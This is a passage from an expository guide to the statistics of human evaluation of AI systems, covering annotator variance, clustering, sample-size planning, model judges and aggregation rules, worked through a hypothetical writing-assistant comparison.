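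A smaller lead can disappear. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own benchmark, in which three Bangla speakers rated the emojis that eight language models chose to sum up 290 sentences. That made 6,960 ratings with none missing. They compared the spread between models with two kinds of noise:

| Noise used for comparison | F (spread between models ÷ noise) | p-value | Pairs of models with a significant difference |
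|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variation in single ratings | 18.62 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 19 of 28 |
| Annotators' differing preferences between models | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0 of 28 |

The comparison with annotators' preferences is the right one for a claim about Bangla speakers in general. Only 5 of the 28 differences were in the same direction for all three annotators. In the paper's results, removing one annotator changed the winning model in two cases out of three, not in all three as stated in the abstract. The models may still differ in quality, because a test based on three people can detect only very large differences.

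Sadab and Sakhawat also estimate that 27 annotators would be enough to rank the models reliably. They appear to treat the whole observed spread between models as real. With an F below 1, differences between annotators are enough to explain the spread, so the data don't support any particular number of annotators.

Statisticians disagree about how many random slopes to include. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* reports growing evidence that researchers should fit slopes as standard practice, because omitting them can inflate false positives. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* describes the opposing concern that unnecessary slopes reduce power and can make a model too complex for the data. In a comparison of A and B, the slope for annotators' leans is worth keeping because the conclusion depends directly on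 it.

Some sources of variation can't have their own term in any model. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, notes that random slopes are indistinguishable from residual error when each person gives only one answer per condition. The residual in the comparison of A and B likewise combines annotators' tastes for particular drafts with their inconsistency. This doesn't affect the standard error of the win rate, because the contributions of both shrink as judgements accumulate.

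### False positives in evaluations of summaries

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how much these errors matter in practice. They first surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarising systems from 2017 to 2019. Almost half had no statistical analysis, and the most common tests in the rest assumed independent judgements. Only 26 fully described how they divided the work between annotators.

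Steen and Markert then ran their own evaluations of coherence and repetition. They took 100 news articles, each with summaries from four systems and a human-written reference summary, and split the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three annotators judged all 25 summaries in a block, and nobody judged more than one block, so each evaluation collected 1,500 judgements from 60 people. For both coherence and repetition, one evaluation had annotators rate the summaries from 1 to 7, and another had them rank the five summaries of each article without ties.

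| | Agreement on individual summaries (Krippendorff's alpha) | Split-half reliability of system scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, rankings | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, rankings | 0.18 | 0.91 |

To calculate split-half reliability, they randomly divided the judgements into two halves that shared no annotators or articles, and correlated the systems' average scores across the two halves. They repeated this 1,000 times. The correlations were very high despite the low agreement on individual summaries.

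These correlations depend on how different the systems are. Average coherence ratings ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, and large gaps are easy to reproduce. For repetition, the ratings could not distinguish the two best sources, which scored 6.14 and 5.85. A high split-half correlation for five varied systems therefore doesn't mean the same study could distinguish two versions of one product.

Rankings worked better for coherence, and ratings worked better for repetition. Most summaries had no repetition, and Steen and Markert suggest that annotators who had to rank them did so arbitrarily.

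To count false positives, they fitted an ordinal mixed model to the ratings, with random intercepts and slopes for both annotators and articles. They then set the differences between systems to zero, generated artificial ratings from the model and applied ordinary tests, so any significant result was a false positive. With 100 articles, three judgements per summary and only three annotators in total, about 40% of tests were significant at the 5% level. With 60 annotators, as in their own design, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single article and the analysis averaged the judgements of each article.

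Steen and Markert suggest either using a mixed model or averaging all the judgements within each block. Their design has 20 blocks that share no annotators or articles, so it gives 20 independent averages that an ordinary test can handle. They also found that, for the same number of judgements, giving each annotator different articles distinguished the systems better than collecting several judgements of each summary.

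### Tracking annotators across items

An analysis that includes several ratings per item can still go wrong if it doesn't account for who gave them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this with DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by the same 123 people. They drew artificial datasets from the real ratings in two ways. The untracked version used a new random set of raters for each conversation, while the tracked version used one random set for all of them, so a lenient rater's leniency affected every conversation.

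The researchers then used each dataset to compare two simulated AI models. They drew both models' answers from the same pool of human ratings but altered 30% of the second model's answers at random, so it was worse by construction. One measure was accuracy, the share of conversations on which a model's most common answer matched the most common human answer. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation didn't track raters and 0.045 when it did.

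Both values are below 0.05, so the conclusion would not change here. It did change when the difference was smaller, with 20% of answers altered. The difference in accuracy was significant with 25,000 untracked ratings, but with tracked ratings it was not significant even at 50,000, the largest number tried. On a second dataset, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, preserving the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

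The direction matters more than the exact p-values. The table lists the lowest p-value among several numbers of ratings per item, and DICES-350 was the only dataset in which every rater rated every item. Human ratings also served as the reference for simulated models, whereas the writing-assistant annotators judge the drafts directly. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, which seems to contradict Steen and Markert, but the measures Pandita and colleagues use need a dependable human answer for each item, while a win rate needs only an average over items.

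The writing-assistant team should therefore store an anonymous identifier for each annotator with every judgement, because without it no later analysis can account for differences between annotators.

### Simpler ways to allow for annotators

There are alternatives to a mixed model. The table shows the approximate standard error that several methods would give for the design with 30 annotators and 200 items. The correct value is 0.030.

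| Method | Typical standard error |
|---|---|
| Treat all 600 judgements as independent | 0.020 |
| Cluster by item only | 0.024 |
| Average per annotator | 0.027 |
| Two-way clustering | 0.030 |
| Resample both items and annotators | 0.042 |

Averaging per annotator is the easiest method to explain. The analyst calculates B's win rate for each person and applies an ordinary t-test to the 30 win rates. This leaves out the uncertainty from people sharing the same items, which is small here. In the team's plan it would give 0.042, close to the correct 0.043. The method works best when everyone has done about the same amount of work on a similar mix of requests.

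Two-way clustering allows for both groupings without assuming a particular distribution for the leans. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, calculate the variance three times: once letting judgements by the same annotator correlate, once letting judgements of the same item correlate, and once with neither. They add the first two results and subtract the third, which both of them include. On average, the example gives

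$$\frac{0.44 + 0.35 - 0.25}{600} = 0.0009,$$

and the square root is 0.030. The 0.44 is 20 × 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.19, because each annotator's lean affects 20 judgements. The 0.35 is 3 × 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.19, because three people judge each item.

The method relies on having many annotators and many items. With few of either, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, propose using the largest of the two-way, annotator-only and item-only standard errors. They also recommend a version that recalculates the result leaving out one annotator or item at a time, which was often more accurate in their simulations. The usual critical value comes from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller number of groups. It is 4.30 for three annotators and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the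 number grows.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, means drawing many new datasets at random from the existing one and measuring how much the result varies. The conclusions depend heavily on what the analyst draws. Drawing individual judgements repeats the naive error. In the short-story study, drawing pairs of stories gave 10 clear winners among 18 combinations of match-up and quality, while drawing annotators gave 5, as did the mixed model.

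Owen recommends resampling both items and annotators. This usually overstates the uncertainty slightly, but the overstatement is larger when most of the variance is residual, as it is for A and B. Using the resulting uncertainty estimate of 0.042 would protect against false positives but considerably reduce statistical power.

### Rasch models of severity

Sometimes the team needs to know how strict each annotator is. A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates this for every person, along with the quality of every output, on one scale. In the form that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use, the log-odds of choosing category $k$ over the category below it are

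$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the text's score, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to get a high rating on question $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching category $k$. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to people's ratings of summaries. Suppose a typical annotator who can only give a draft a 3 or a 4 is equally likely to choose either. An annotator whose severity is one unit higher would choose the 4 only 27% of the time.

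The statistical model can correct scores when different people rated different drafts, as long as some shared drafts link the raters. When the model fits poorly, its users take this as a sign of problems with the questions or the raters, instead of adding terms until it fits. Sachdeva and Boudol applied it to hate-speech ratings by nine language models. The language models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (an alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds between the answer options were out of order, a fault in the scale that the high agreement did not reveal.

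The basic Rasch model, however, assumes that a strict annotator is equally strict with A and B, so an annotator who favours B would still distort the comparison. The model does not help with the usefulness question, where severity cancels out. It is more relevant to accuracy, because the team reports how often each version makes a serious error, and a strict annotator will find more errors in both. With only ten accuracy annotators and 50 shared pairs, the severity estimates would be rough, but the team could use them to spot an annotator who was applying a different definition of "serious".

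### When there are only two or three annotators

Three annotators provide little information about a population, whatever the method. If the true annotator variance is 0.01 and three people judge 200 items each, the estimated variance could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.04. In about one study in twelve, the estimate would be exactly zero, which is called a singular fit. The mixed model's standard error would then exclude variation between annotators, even though three annotators are too few to justify excluding it.

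Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups: five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They found no systematic test of error rates to support any of these rules. In their simulations, with two to eight groups, the safest approach was to start with a mixed model and treat the groups as fixed if the fit was singular. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* found that, with fewer than five groups, estimates of the main effect remained reliable but the estimated variance between groups could be biased.

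Treating annotators as fixed also changes the target quantity. The study then estimates how often these particular people prefer B, and no longer needs to know how much other people differ from them. For the three annotators and 200 items, the margins of error are very different:

| Claim | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| These three people's preferences on requests like these | about 5 points |
| Annotators in general, if the team knew that the variance was 0.01 | about 12 points |
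| Annotators in general, with the variance estimated from these three | about 26 points |

Sometimes a company needs the narrow claim. Messing treats model judges as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose and don't want to generalise to all possible judges. If three senior editors must approve every template that the writing assistant produces, their preferences are the ones that matter. Even then, the analysis has to account for the editors judging the same items, because the naive test would have a false-positive rate of about 9%.

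The same limit applies to other groupings. *PLURAL* (2026) had participants from India, Brazil and Japan compare its model with an unmodified one, and included random effects for participant, question and country in its analysis. Participants preferred the new model 66% of the time overall (72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant). Three countries are too few to estimate how much preferences vary around the world, so the 66% is best read as a result about those three.

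A team with three annotators should therefore write "our three annotators preferred B in 55% of comparisons" rather than "people prefer B". It should also publish B's win rate for each annotator. Win rates of 54%, 55% and 56% suggest that the annotators share a slight preference for B. Win rates of 40%, 55% and 70% have the same average but show that the result depends on which annotators took part.

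With ten annotators for usefulness, the writing-assistant team can aim for the wider claim, but if the true variance is 0.01, the mixed model would still estimate it at zero in roughly one study in ten. The team therefore fits the ordinal mixed model, also calculates the per-annotator average, and reports the wider of the two confidence intervals for B's win rate.

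## Planning the sample size and spending the budget

So far the writing-assistant team has used 600 judgements without checking whether that is enough. The number it needs depends on how small a difference between A and B the company needs to detect.

### The smallest difference worth detecting

The company should choose this difference based on what would change its decision. Replacing A means new testing, new help pages and some annoyed customers, so a 51% win rate for B might not justify the switch. If the company would switch at 55%, the team needs a study that would probably detect a win rate that high, whether or not anyone expects B to achieve it.

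Assume first that the $n$ judgements are independent. B's win rate then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, and a test at the 5% level reports a difference when the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 80% power, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The difference $d$ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

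$$n = 0.25\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2 = 0.25\left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2 = 784.$$

Halving the gap between the win rate and 50% quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. Detecting a win rate of 60% takes 196 judgements, and detecting one of 52% takes 4,900. Ties lower the variance, so if 40% of judgements are ties that each count as half a win, 470 judgements are enough to detect a win rate of 55%.

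The same formula works for other outcomes if the analyst replaces 0.25 with the variance of one measurement. Suppose B passes the accuracy gate only if the 95% confidence interval for its serious-error rate minus A's lies entirely below two percentage points. Suppose also that each version makes serious errors on 6% of prompts, and that both do on 4%. Exactly one version then makes a serious error on another 4% of prompts, so the difference has a variance of 0.04 per prompt. For B to pass 80% of the time, the team needs 0.04 × (2.8/0.02)² = 784 pairs. With the planned 250 pairs, B would pass only about 35% of the time, even though it is exactly as accurate as A.

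Many differences between systems are smaller than a study can detect. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems that Microsoft had run over two years. Each comparison had about 1,200 judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, the comparisons could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on such a scale would take 10,000 judgements, even from perfect annotators.

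### Four ways to spend 600 judgements

The figure of 784 is too low for a real study because judgements by the same annotator or of the same item are not independent. With the invented variances from the random-effects model, the variance of B's win rate is

$$\frac{0.05}{N} + \frac{0.01}{R} + \frac{0.19}{NK},$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $R$ the number of annotators and $K$ the number of judgements per item. The detectable difference is again 2.8 standard errors. The table gives all 600 judgements to the usefulness question. Its last column assumes that interviewing, training and supervising an annotator costs £60 and each judgement costs £2.

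| Items ($N$) | Judgements per item ($K$) | Annotators ($R$) | Standard error (points) | Detectable difference (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 | 17.5 | £1,380 |
| 200 | 3 | 30 | 3.0 | 8.4 | £3,000 |
| 600 | 1 | 30 | 2.7 | 7.6 | £3,000 |
| 600 | 1 | 60 | 2.4 | 6.7 | £4,800 |

The first row understates the detectable difference, because the team would have to estimate the annotator variance from three people. With the critical value for three annotators (4.30), the detectable difference is about 35 points.

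Going from 3 annotators to 30 helps far more than tripling the number of items. Still, none of the four plans can reliably detect a five-point lead. With 30 annotators, no number of judgements would be enough, because the annotator term alone would keep the smallest detectable difference at 5.1 points. With 60 annotators, the team would need about 1,580 judgements, costing roughly £6,750.

The team can also work out how many judgements to ask of each annotator. If recruiting one costs $a$, a judgement costs $b$ and each item gets one judgement, the variance for a given budget is lowest when each annotator makes

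$$m = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.19}{0.01}\cdot\frac{a}{b}} = \sqrt{24\,\frac{a}{b}}$$

judgements. At £60 and £2, that is about 27. With £4,800, the team would therefore do better to hire 42 people for 27 judgements each, which brings the detectable difference down to 5.9 points, than to hire 60 people for 10 each. Reading time changes the answer because it sets the price of a judgement. If the drafts were long reports and each judgement cost £6, the best number would fall to about 15.

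To measure usefulness, the team plans to have ten annotators make 30 judgements each, which is close to the best split at these prices. But this gives only 300 judgements and a standard error of 4.3 points, so the detectable difference is about 12 points, or between 13 and 14 after allowing for the small number of annotators. If B's true win rate is 55%, the study has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting its lead. The company decides not to pay for a study more than five times as expensive, so it has to treat this one as a search for a large lead. A result that is not significant will provide very little evidence about whether B is five points better.

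### Estimating power by simulation

The formula does not cover everything the team plans to do. It leaves out unequal workloads, exclusions and the rule of reporting the wider of two confidence intervals. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating power by simulation, which can include all of these:

1. Write a program that generates artificial judgements for the planned numbers of items and annotators, using an assumed difference between the systems and assumed variances.
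2. Choose the statistical test and significance level that the real study will use.
3. Generate one artificial dataset, calculate the difference between the systems, and run the test.
4. Repeat the previous step thousands of times.
5. Count the share of repetitions in which the test is significant and the difference has the right sign. This share is the estimated power.

For A and B, the program would randomly draw each annotator's lean towards one version and one version's advantage on each request. It would then use both to draw a choice for each judgement. Repeating the simulation a thousand times estimates the power to within about 2.5 percentage points when the power is near 80%.

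Calculating the sample size takes more inputs for ratings than for pairwise choices. Card and colleagues list seven: the baseline score, the difference between the systems, the variance between workers, the variance in how workers respond to each system, the two corresponding variances for items, and the residual variance. They estimated these from several large datasets and simulated three workers rating 100 items, the most common design among papers from a 2019 conference. With the variances found in most of the datasets, this design had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

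When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the difference between systems. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B. A sample of 100 people is enough to detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 30% of the time, but significant results from the smaller sample exaggerate B's lead much more. In the writing-assistant study, the standard error is 4.3 points, so B needs an observed win rate of about 58% or more to reach significance. If the true rate is 55%, any significant result in B's favour will overstate it.

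### What a pilot can supply

The simulation's accuracy depends on its inputs. Card and colleagues suggest taking these inputs from earlier studies, similar datasets or a pilot, and calculating power for a range of values instead of a single guess.

The rubric pilot, with three people and 20 pairs, is too small to estimate how much annotators differ. Suppose the team ran a larger one in which five people each judged 20 different pairs. If the true annotator variance is 0.01, about three such pilots in ten would estimate it at zero, and a few would put it near 0.05. For a study with 30 annotators and 600 items, these estimates lead to very different plans:

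| Assumed annotator variance | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 |
| 0.02, about the median in the short-story study | 9.1 |
| 0.05 | 12.7 |

A team that relied on a pilot estimate of zero would wrongly expect to detect a lead of under six points. Planning for a value near the top of the plausible range is safer, as is combining the pilot with results from similar studies. This pilot also cannot separate the item variance from the residual, because no two people judge the same pair.

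The team should base the smallest difference worth detecting on the company's decision, not on the pilot's result. B's win rate in those 100 judgements would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the pilot could show a lead of 15 points by chance, and the team could wrongly conclude that a tiny study is enough.

### One judgement per item or many

If $R$ annotators make a fixed total of $T = NK$ judgements, the variance of the win rate is

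$$\frac{0.05K + 0.19}{T} + \frac{0.01}{R}.$$

Raising $K$ increases the first term and doesn't change the second, so one judgement per item is best. Steen and Markert likewise found that new articles distinguished summarising systems better than repeated judgements did. The team still shows 50 pairs to two annotators so that it can measure agreement, but this repetition raises the standard error by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

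The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing a new item. If preparing an item costs $c$ and a judgement costs $b$, the best number of judgements per item is about $\sqrt{(0.19/0.05)(c/b)}$. For example, if an expert has to write a reference answer for each item, at four times the cost of a judgement, the best number is about four.

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about this choice. In *Don't Label Twice* (2024, revised April 2026), Dorner and Hardt studied how to compare two classifiers that answer yes or no. Annotators label a test set, a majority vote settles each item's label, and the classifier that matches more of those labels wins. They proved that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of choosing the better classifier.

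A short calculation shows why, when comparing two classifiers, it is better to label more items once than a third as many items three times. Suppose each label is correct 70% of the time, so a majority of three is correct 78.4% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the accuracy of the labels. Voting therefore increases the gap from 0.40 to 0.568 of its true size, a gain of 42%. But with a third as many items, the noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 73%. The gain from three labels can never exceed 50%, so labeling more items is always better. This comparison is only suggestive, and the full proof uses a theorem about the probability of rare events.

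The proof has several conditions:

- Labels are independent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Where the classifiers disagree, labels are at least as accurate on the items that the better classifier gets right as on those it gets wrong. A worse classifier that had trained on part of the test set could break this condition by repeating the annotators' mistakes.
- Uneven difficulty does not weaken majority votes much more on the items that the better classifier gets wrong.
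- Unlabelled items cost almost nothing, and the aim is to rank the classifiers, not to measure the accuracy of one precisely.

Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception. The theorem assumes that labels are drawn independently from a large crowd, so it doesn't cover a study in which ten people make all the judgements. It also assumes that each item has a correct answer, and the usefulness question has none. For A and B, the variance formula is the more direct argument.

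Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used real judgements to test whether to collect more ratings per output or cover more documents. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, with three translators judging each output. The researchers drew many small simulated studies from these data and measured stability as how often a second study put the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Studies with one rating per output were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings and half as many documents. Having one translator judge every system's version of a document helped even more, and roughly doubled stability for German. The researchers had only three ratings per output, so they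 could not test larger numbers, and they warn that less expert raters might give a different result.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), however, conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that the smallest adequate budget almost always used more than ten responses per item. Both studies simulated human responses from real datasets, mostly about offensive language, and compared them with two artificial models, one deliberately made worse than the other.

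The two groups may disagree because they estimate different things. A win rate needs only an average over items, but measuring how opinion divides on each item requires answers from more than one person per item. If 60% of people call a comment offensive and a model does so 90% of the time, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 30 percentage points. With only one human answer, the estimated human share would be either 0% or 100%.

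*Forest vs Tree* allows a direct test of this explanation because it applied several measures to the same data. The table shows its results alongside those of the other studies.

| Study | What it estimates | Best number of judgements per item |
|---|---|---|
| Dorner and Hardt | Which classifier is right more often | 1 |
| Riley and colleagues | Order of systems by average quality | 1, compared with 2 |
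| Pandita and colleagues | How often a model matches the most common human answer | 1 or 2 in four datasets, 100 in a fifth |
| Pandita and colleagues | Total variation between model and human answers | 40 to 240 |
| Homan and colleagues | On how many items one model is closer to the average human rating | Few, with more items |
| Homan and colleagues | Average distance from the average human rating | Up to about 100 |

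The best number of raters per item depends on the measure, even when the data stay the same, so most of the dispute comes from differences in what is being measured. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) make the same distinction in their own summary of *Forest vs Tree*, favoring more items for checking a model against the majority answer and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

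The dataset that needed 100 responses for the most common answer had 12 possible answers. In further simulations with uneven categories, the best number of responses for this measure rose from 1 with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. When there are many possible answers, a single response is a poor guide to the most common answer. Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers only two possible answers, and they list the case of more than two as an open problem.

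The simulations are probably also biased towards collecting many responses per item. The worse model is a copy of the better one with random errors added, so it is likely to be worse on most items in much the same way, and a few items are enough to reveal the difference. In the dataset with 12 possible answers, the lowest p-value for total variation came from a budget of 250 responses with 240 per item, which leaves only one item. A real system may be better on emails and worse on stories, and collecting more ratings of one email would not reveal that. Pandita and colleagues say that they did not explore other kinds of error and had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected data. Homan and colleagues also ignore that the same person usually rates many items.

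A low p-value also doesn't always mean the estimate is precise. For total variation, the confidence intervals in the five datasets were narrowest with one to eight responses per item. The p-values fell with more responses partly because the measured difference between the models grew.

The company wants to know which version wins more often, so the team collects one judgement for most pairs. To find the requests that most divide the company's users, the team would need many people to judge each pair.

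### Stopping early

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are significant raises the false-positive rate, because each check is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance. With three equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the rate is about 11%.

Planned *interim looks* solve this by using a stricter threshold. Under the Pocock correction, a study with three looks stops at the first one where the p-value is below 0.0221, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Because the threshold is stricter, the team would have to plan for up to 914 judgements instead of 784 to keep 80% power for a 55% win rate with independent judgements. The study would use about 640 on average if B's win rate really is 55%, and about 900 if the versions are equally good.

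To limit wasted judgements when there is little or no difference, Wei and colleagues added a second rule: they stopped for *futility* whenever the p-value at a look was above 0.5. This rule doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it misses some real differences when the early results are weak. They simulated both rules by resampling the Microsoft comparisons. A study with three looks and futility stopping found significant differences as often as a fixed study with 1,200 judgements, but used 990 on average, 18% fewer.

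How much early stopping saves depends on the mix of comparisons. Many of Microsoft's system pairs were nearly equal and a few were very different, and both kinds can be stopped early. A single comparison near the borderline may save nothing. Futility stopping also reduces the power to detect small differences, so it suits a company willing to miss them.

Wei and colleagues used a test that treats judgements as independent. A writing-assistant study with interim analyses would need standard errors at each one that account for correlation between judgements by the same annotator. It should also recruit new annotators for each stage, because otherwise the second analysis would mostly reflect the same people's tastes as the first. Ten annotators would leave only three or four per stage, too few for a useful interim analysis, so the team runs its study to the end without one.

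Some newer methods allow a team to look at its results as often as it likes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops one for studies in which a model judges everything and people check a selection. The method's confidence intervals remain valid even if the team stops as soon as they are narrow enough.

### Using a model judge to save human judgements

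A model judge can reduce the number of human judgements without replacing them. Suppose people judge 300 randomly chosen pairs and a model judges those pairs and several thousand more. Let $H$ be B's win rate according to people, $M_{\text{shared}}$ its win rate according to the model on the same 300 pairs, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ its win rate according to the model on the remaining pairs. The combined estimate is

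$$H + \lambda\,(M_{\text{rest}} - M_{\text{shared}}).$$

Suppose B's win rate on the 300 shared requests is 55% according to people and 65% according to the model, and the model gives B 62% on the rest. The model's higher rate on the shared requests suggests that they happened to suit B. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the estimate falls to 55 − 0.4 × 3 = 53.8%. If the model judge favours B by a constant amount, that bias cancels because it raises both of the model's win rates equally.

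*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this method, called prediction-powered inference, to comparisons of translation systems. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is a poor judge. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large number of model judgements, the method saves a share of about $\rho^2$ of the human judgements, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and model score differences on the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, it therefore saves only about a quarter of them.

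Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns a similar estimator into a sample-size formula. If a study needs $n^*$ human ratings without a model judge and the model rates $N$ items, the number of human ratings needed is

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1 - \rho^2 n^*/N}.$$

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 ratings if it used only human raters, and $\rho^2$ is 0.70. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. However many items the model rates, the study still needs at least 200 × 0.30 = 60 human ratings.

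The calculation makes three main assumptions: the team chooses items for human rating at random with known probabilities, human ratings are a sound standard, and the team knows $\rho^2$, usually from a pilot. The method does not correct for unreliable raters. If the pilot suggests a $\rho^2$ of 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, Kim's 65 human ratings give the precision of only about 126 ratings instead of the planned 200. Kim therefore advises planning with a deliberately low value of $\rho^2$.

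When the judge is better on some kinds of item than others, people can rate more of the items where it is weak. In the cases Kim examined, this saved at most a further 12.9% of the human ratings.

For single preference judgements, a $\rho^2$ of 0.70 is unrealistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that a model's choices matched people's in 68.34% of Arena comparisons without ties. If people and the model each choose either side about half the time, the correlation is 2 × 0.6834 − 1 = 0.37, so $\rho^2$ is 0.13. The 784 independent judgements from the start of this section would then fall to about 680.

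A better judge would help, but disagreement between people limits the gain. In the variance model for A and B, differences between items make up only 0.05 of the total variance of 0.25, so even a judge that predicted every item's average perfectly would have a $\rho^2$ of 0.20. It couldn't predict which annotator would see the pair or what mood they would be in. Wei and colleagues found a similar limit with crowdworkers' ratings of translations. With a perfect automatic score, each human judgement would have been worth only 1.30 judgements made without one, and with a score that had a correlation of 0.5, only 1.06. For two sets of professional ratings, their formula gives 1.11 and 2.15 with a perfect score, though their table lists 1.20 and 4.33.

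Using many model judges doesn't remove the limit, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the combined answers of 32 models with the distribution of human answers on three language tasks. The models came about as close to that distribution as two to four randomly chosen human answers would. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would hardly improve this.

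A model judge also can't make up for having too few annotators. In the team's plan, a perfect judge with unlimited requests would lower the detectable difference for usefulness only from about 12.1 points to 11.3, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten annotators, whose tastes differ. The team leaves the model judge out of the main comparison and would spend any extra money on recruiting more annotators.

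## Rules for turning disagreeing judgements into a result

After the sessions, the writing-assistant team has hundreds of answers, some of them contradictory. An *aggregation rule* turns individual judgements into a label for each item or a result for the whole study. Two rules can produce different winners from the same answers because they rest on different assumptions about what a disagreement means.

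| Rule | Input | Procedure | Output | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes | Every judgement | Count each system's wins | A win rate | Every judgement deserves equal weight, even if some prompts or annotators supplied more of them |
| Majority per item | Several judgements of each item | Give each item to the system with more votes | Number of items won | A 2–1 split means the same as a 3–0 split |
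| Unanimous items only | Several judgements of each item | Drop every item with a disagreement | Number of remaining items won | The dropped items don't matter |
| Average rating | Ratings on a scale | Add the ratings and divide by their number | A score | The step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5 |
| Median rating | Ratings on a scale | Take the middle rating | A scale point | The distance of the other ratings from the middle doesn't matter |
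| Discussion to consensus | Separate judgements, then a conversation | Annotators talk until they agree | One answer per item | The best argument wins, and not the most confident person |
| Expert adjudicator | Items on which annotators disagree | An expert decides | One answer per item | The expert is right, and so are annotators who agree |
| Dawid–Skene | Overlapping judgements from identifiable annotators | Estimate the annotators' accuracy and the true answers together | A probability for each possible answer | Each item has one true answer, and annotators err independently |

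Among the papers that reported a method, Mei and colleagues found majority votes in 38%, averages in 24% and a consensus process in 17%.

### Ten prompts and three annotators

Suppose three annotators compare A and B on the same ten prompts, and nobody calls a tie. On six prompts, two of them choose A and one chooses B. On the other four, all three choose B.

| Prompts | Split on each prompt | Votes for A | Votes for B |
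|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2–1 to A | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 3–0 to B | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **18** |

Three of the rules give three different results:

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority per prompt | A wins 6–4 | On how many prompts do most of these annotators prefer A? |
| Pooled votes | B wins 18–12 | How often does an annotator prefer B? |
| Unanimous prompts only | B wins 4–0 | Which version wins when all three annotators agree? |

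A's wins are narrow and B's are unanimous. The majority rule ignores that difference, while pooling counts it.

Each of the company's users reads their own drafts, so pooling the votes fits its question about how often a user would prefer B. The majority rule would fit if three senior editors voted on each template and the company published whichever draft won. A would then supply six of the ten templates. Requests with unanimous votes are useful for finding clear examples of what B does better, but counting only those leaves out six of the ten requests, so they are a poor basis for a release decision.

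A different panel might not repeat those narrow wins. If two thirds of all annotators prefer A's draft on each of the six prompts, a new panel of three would pick A by majority vote on any given prompt 74% of the time, but on all six only about one time in six.

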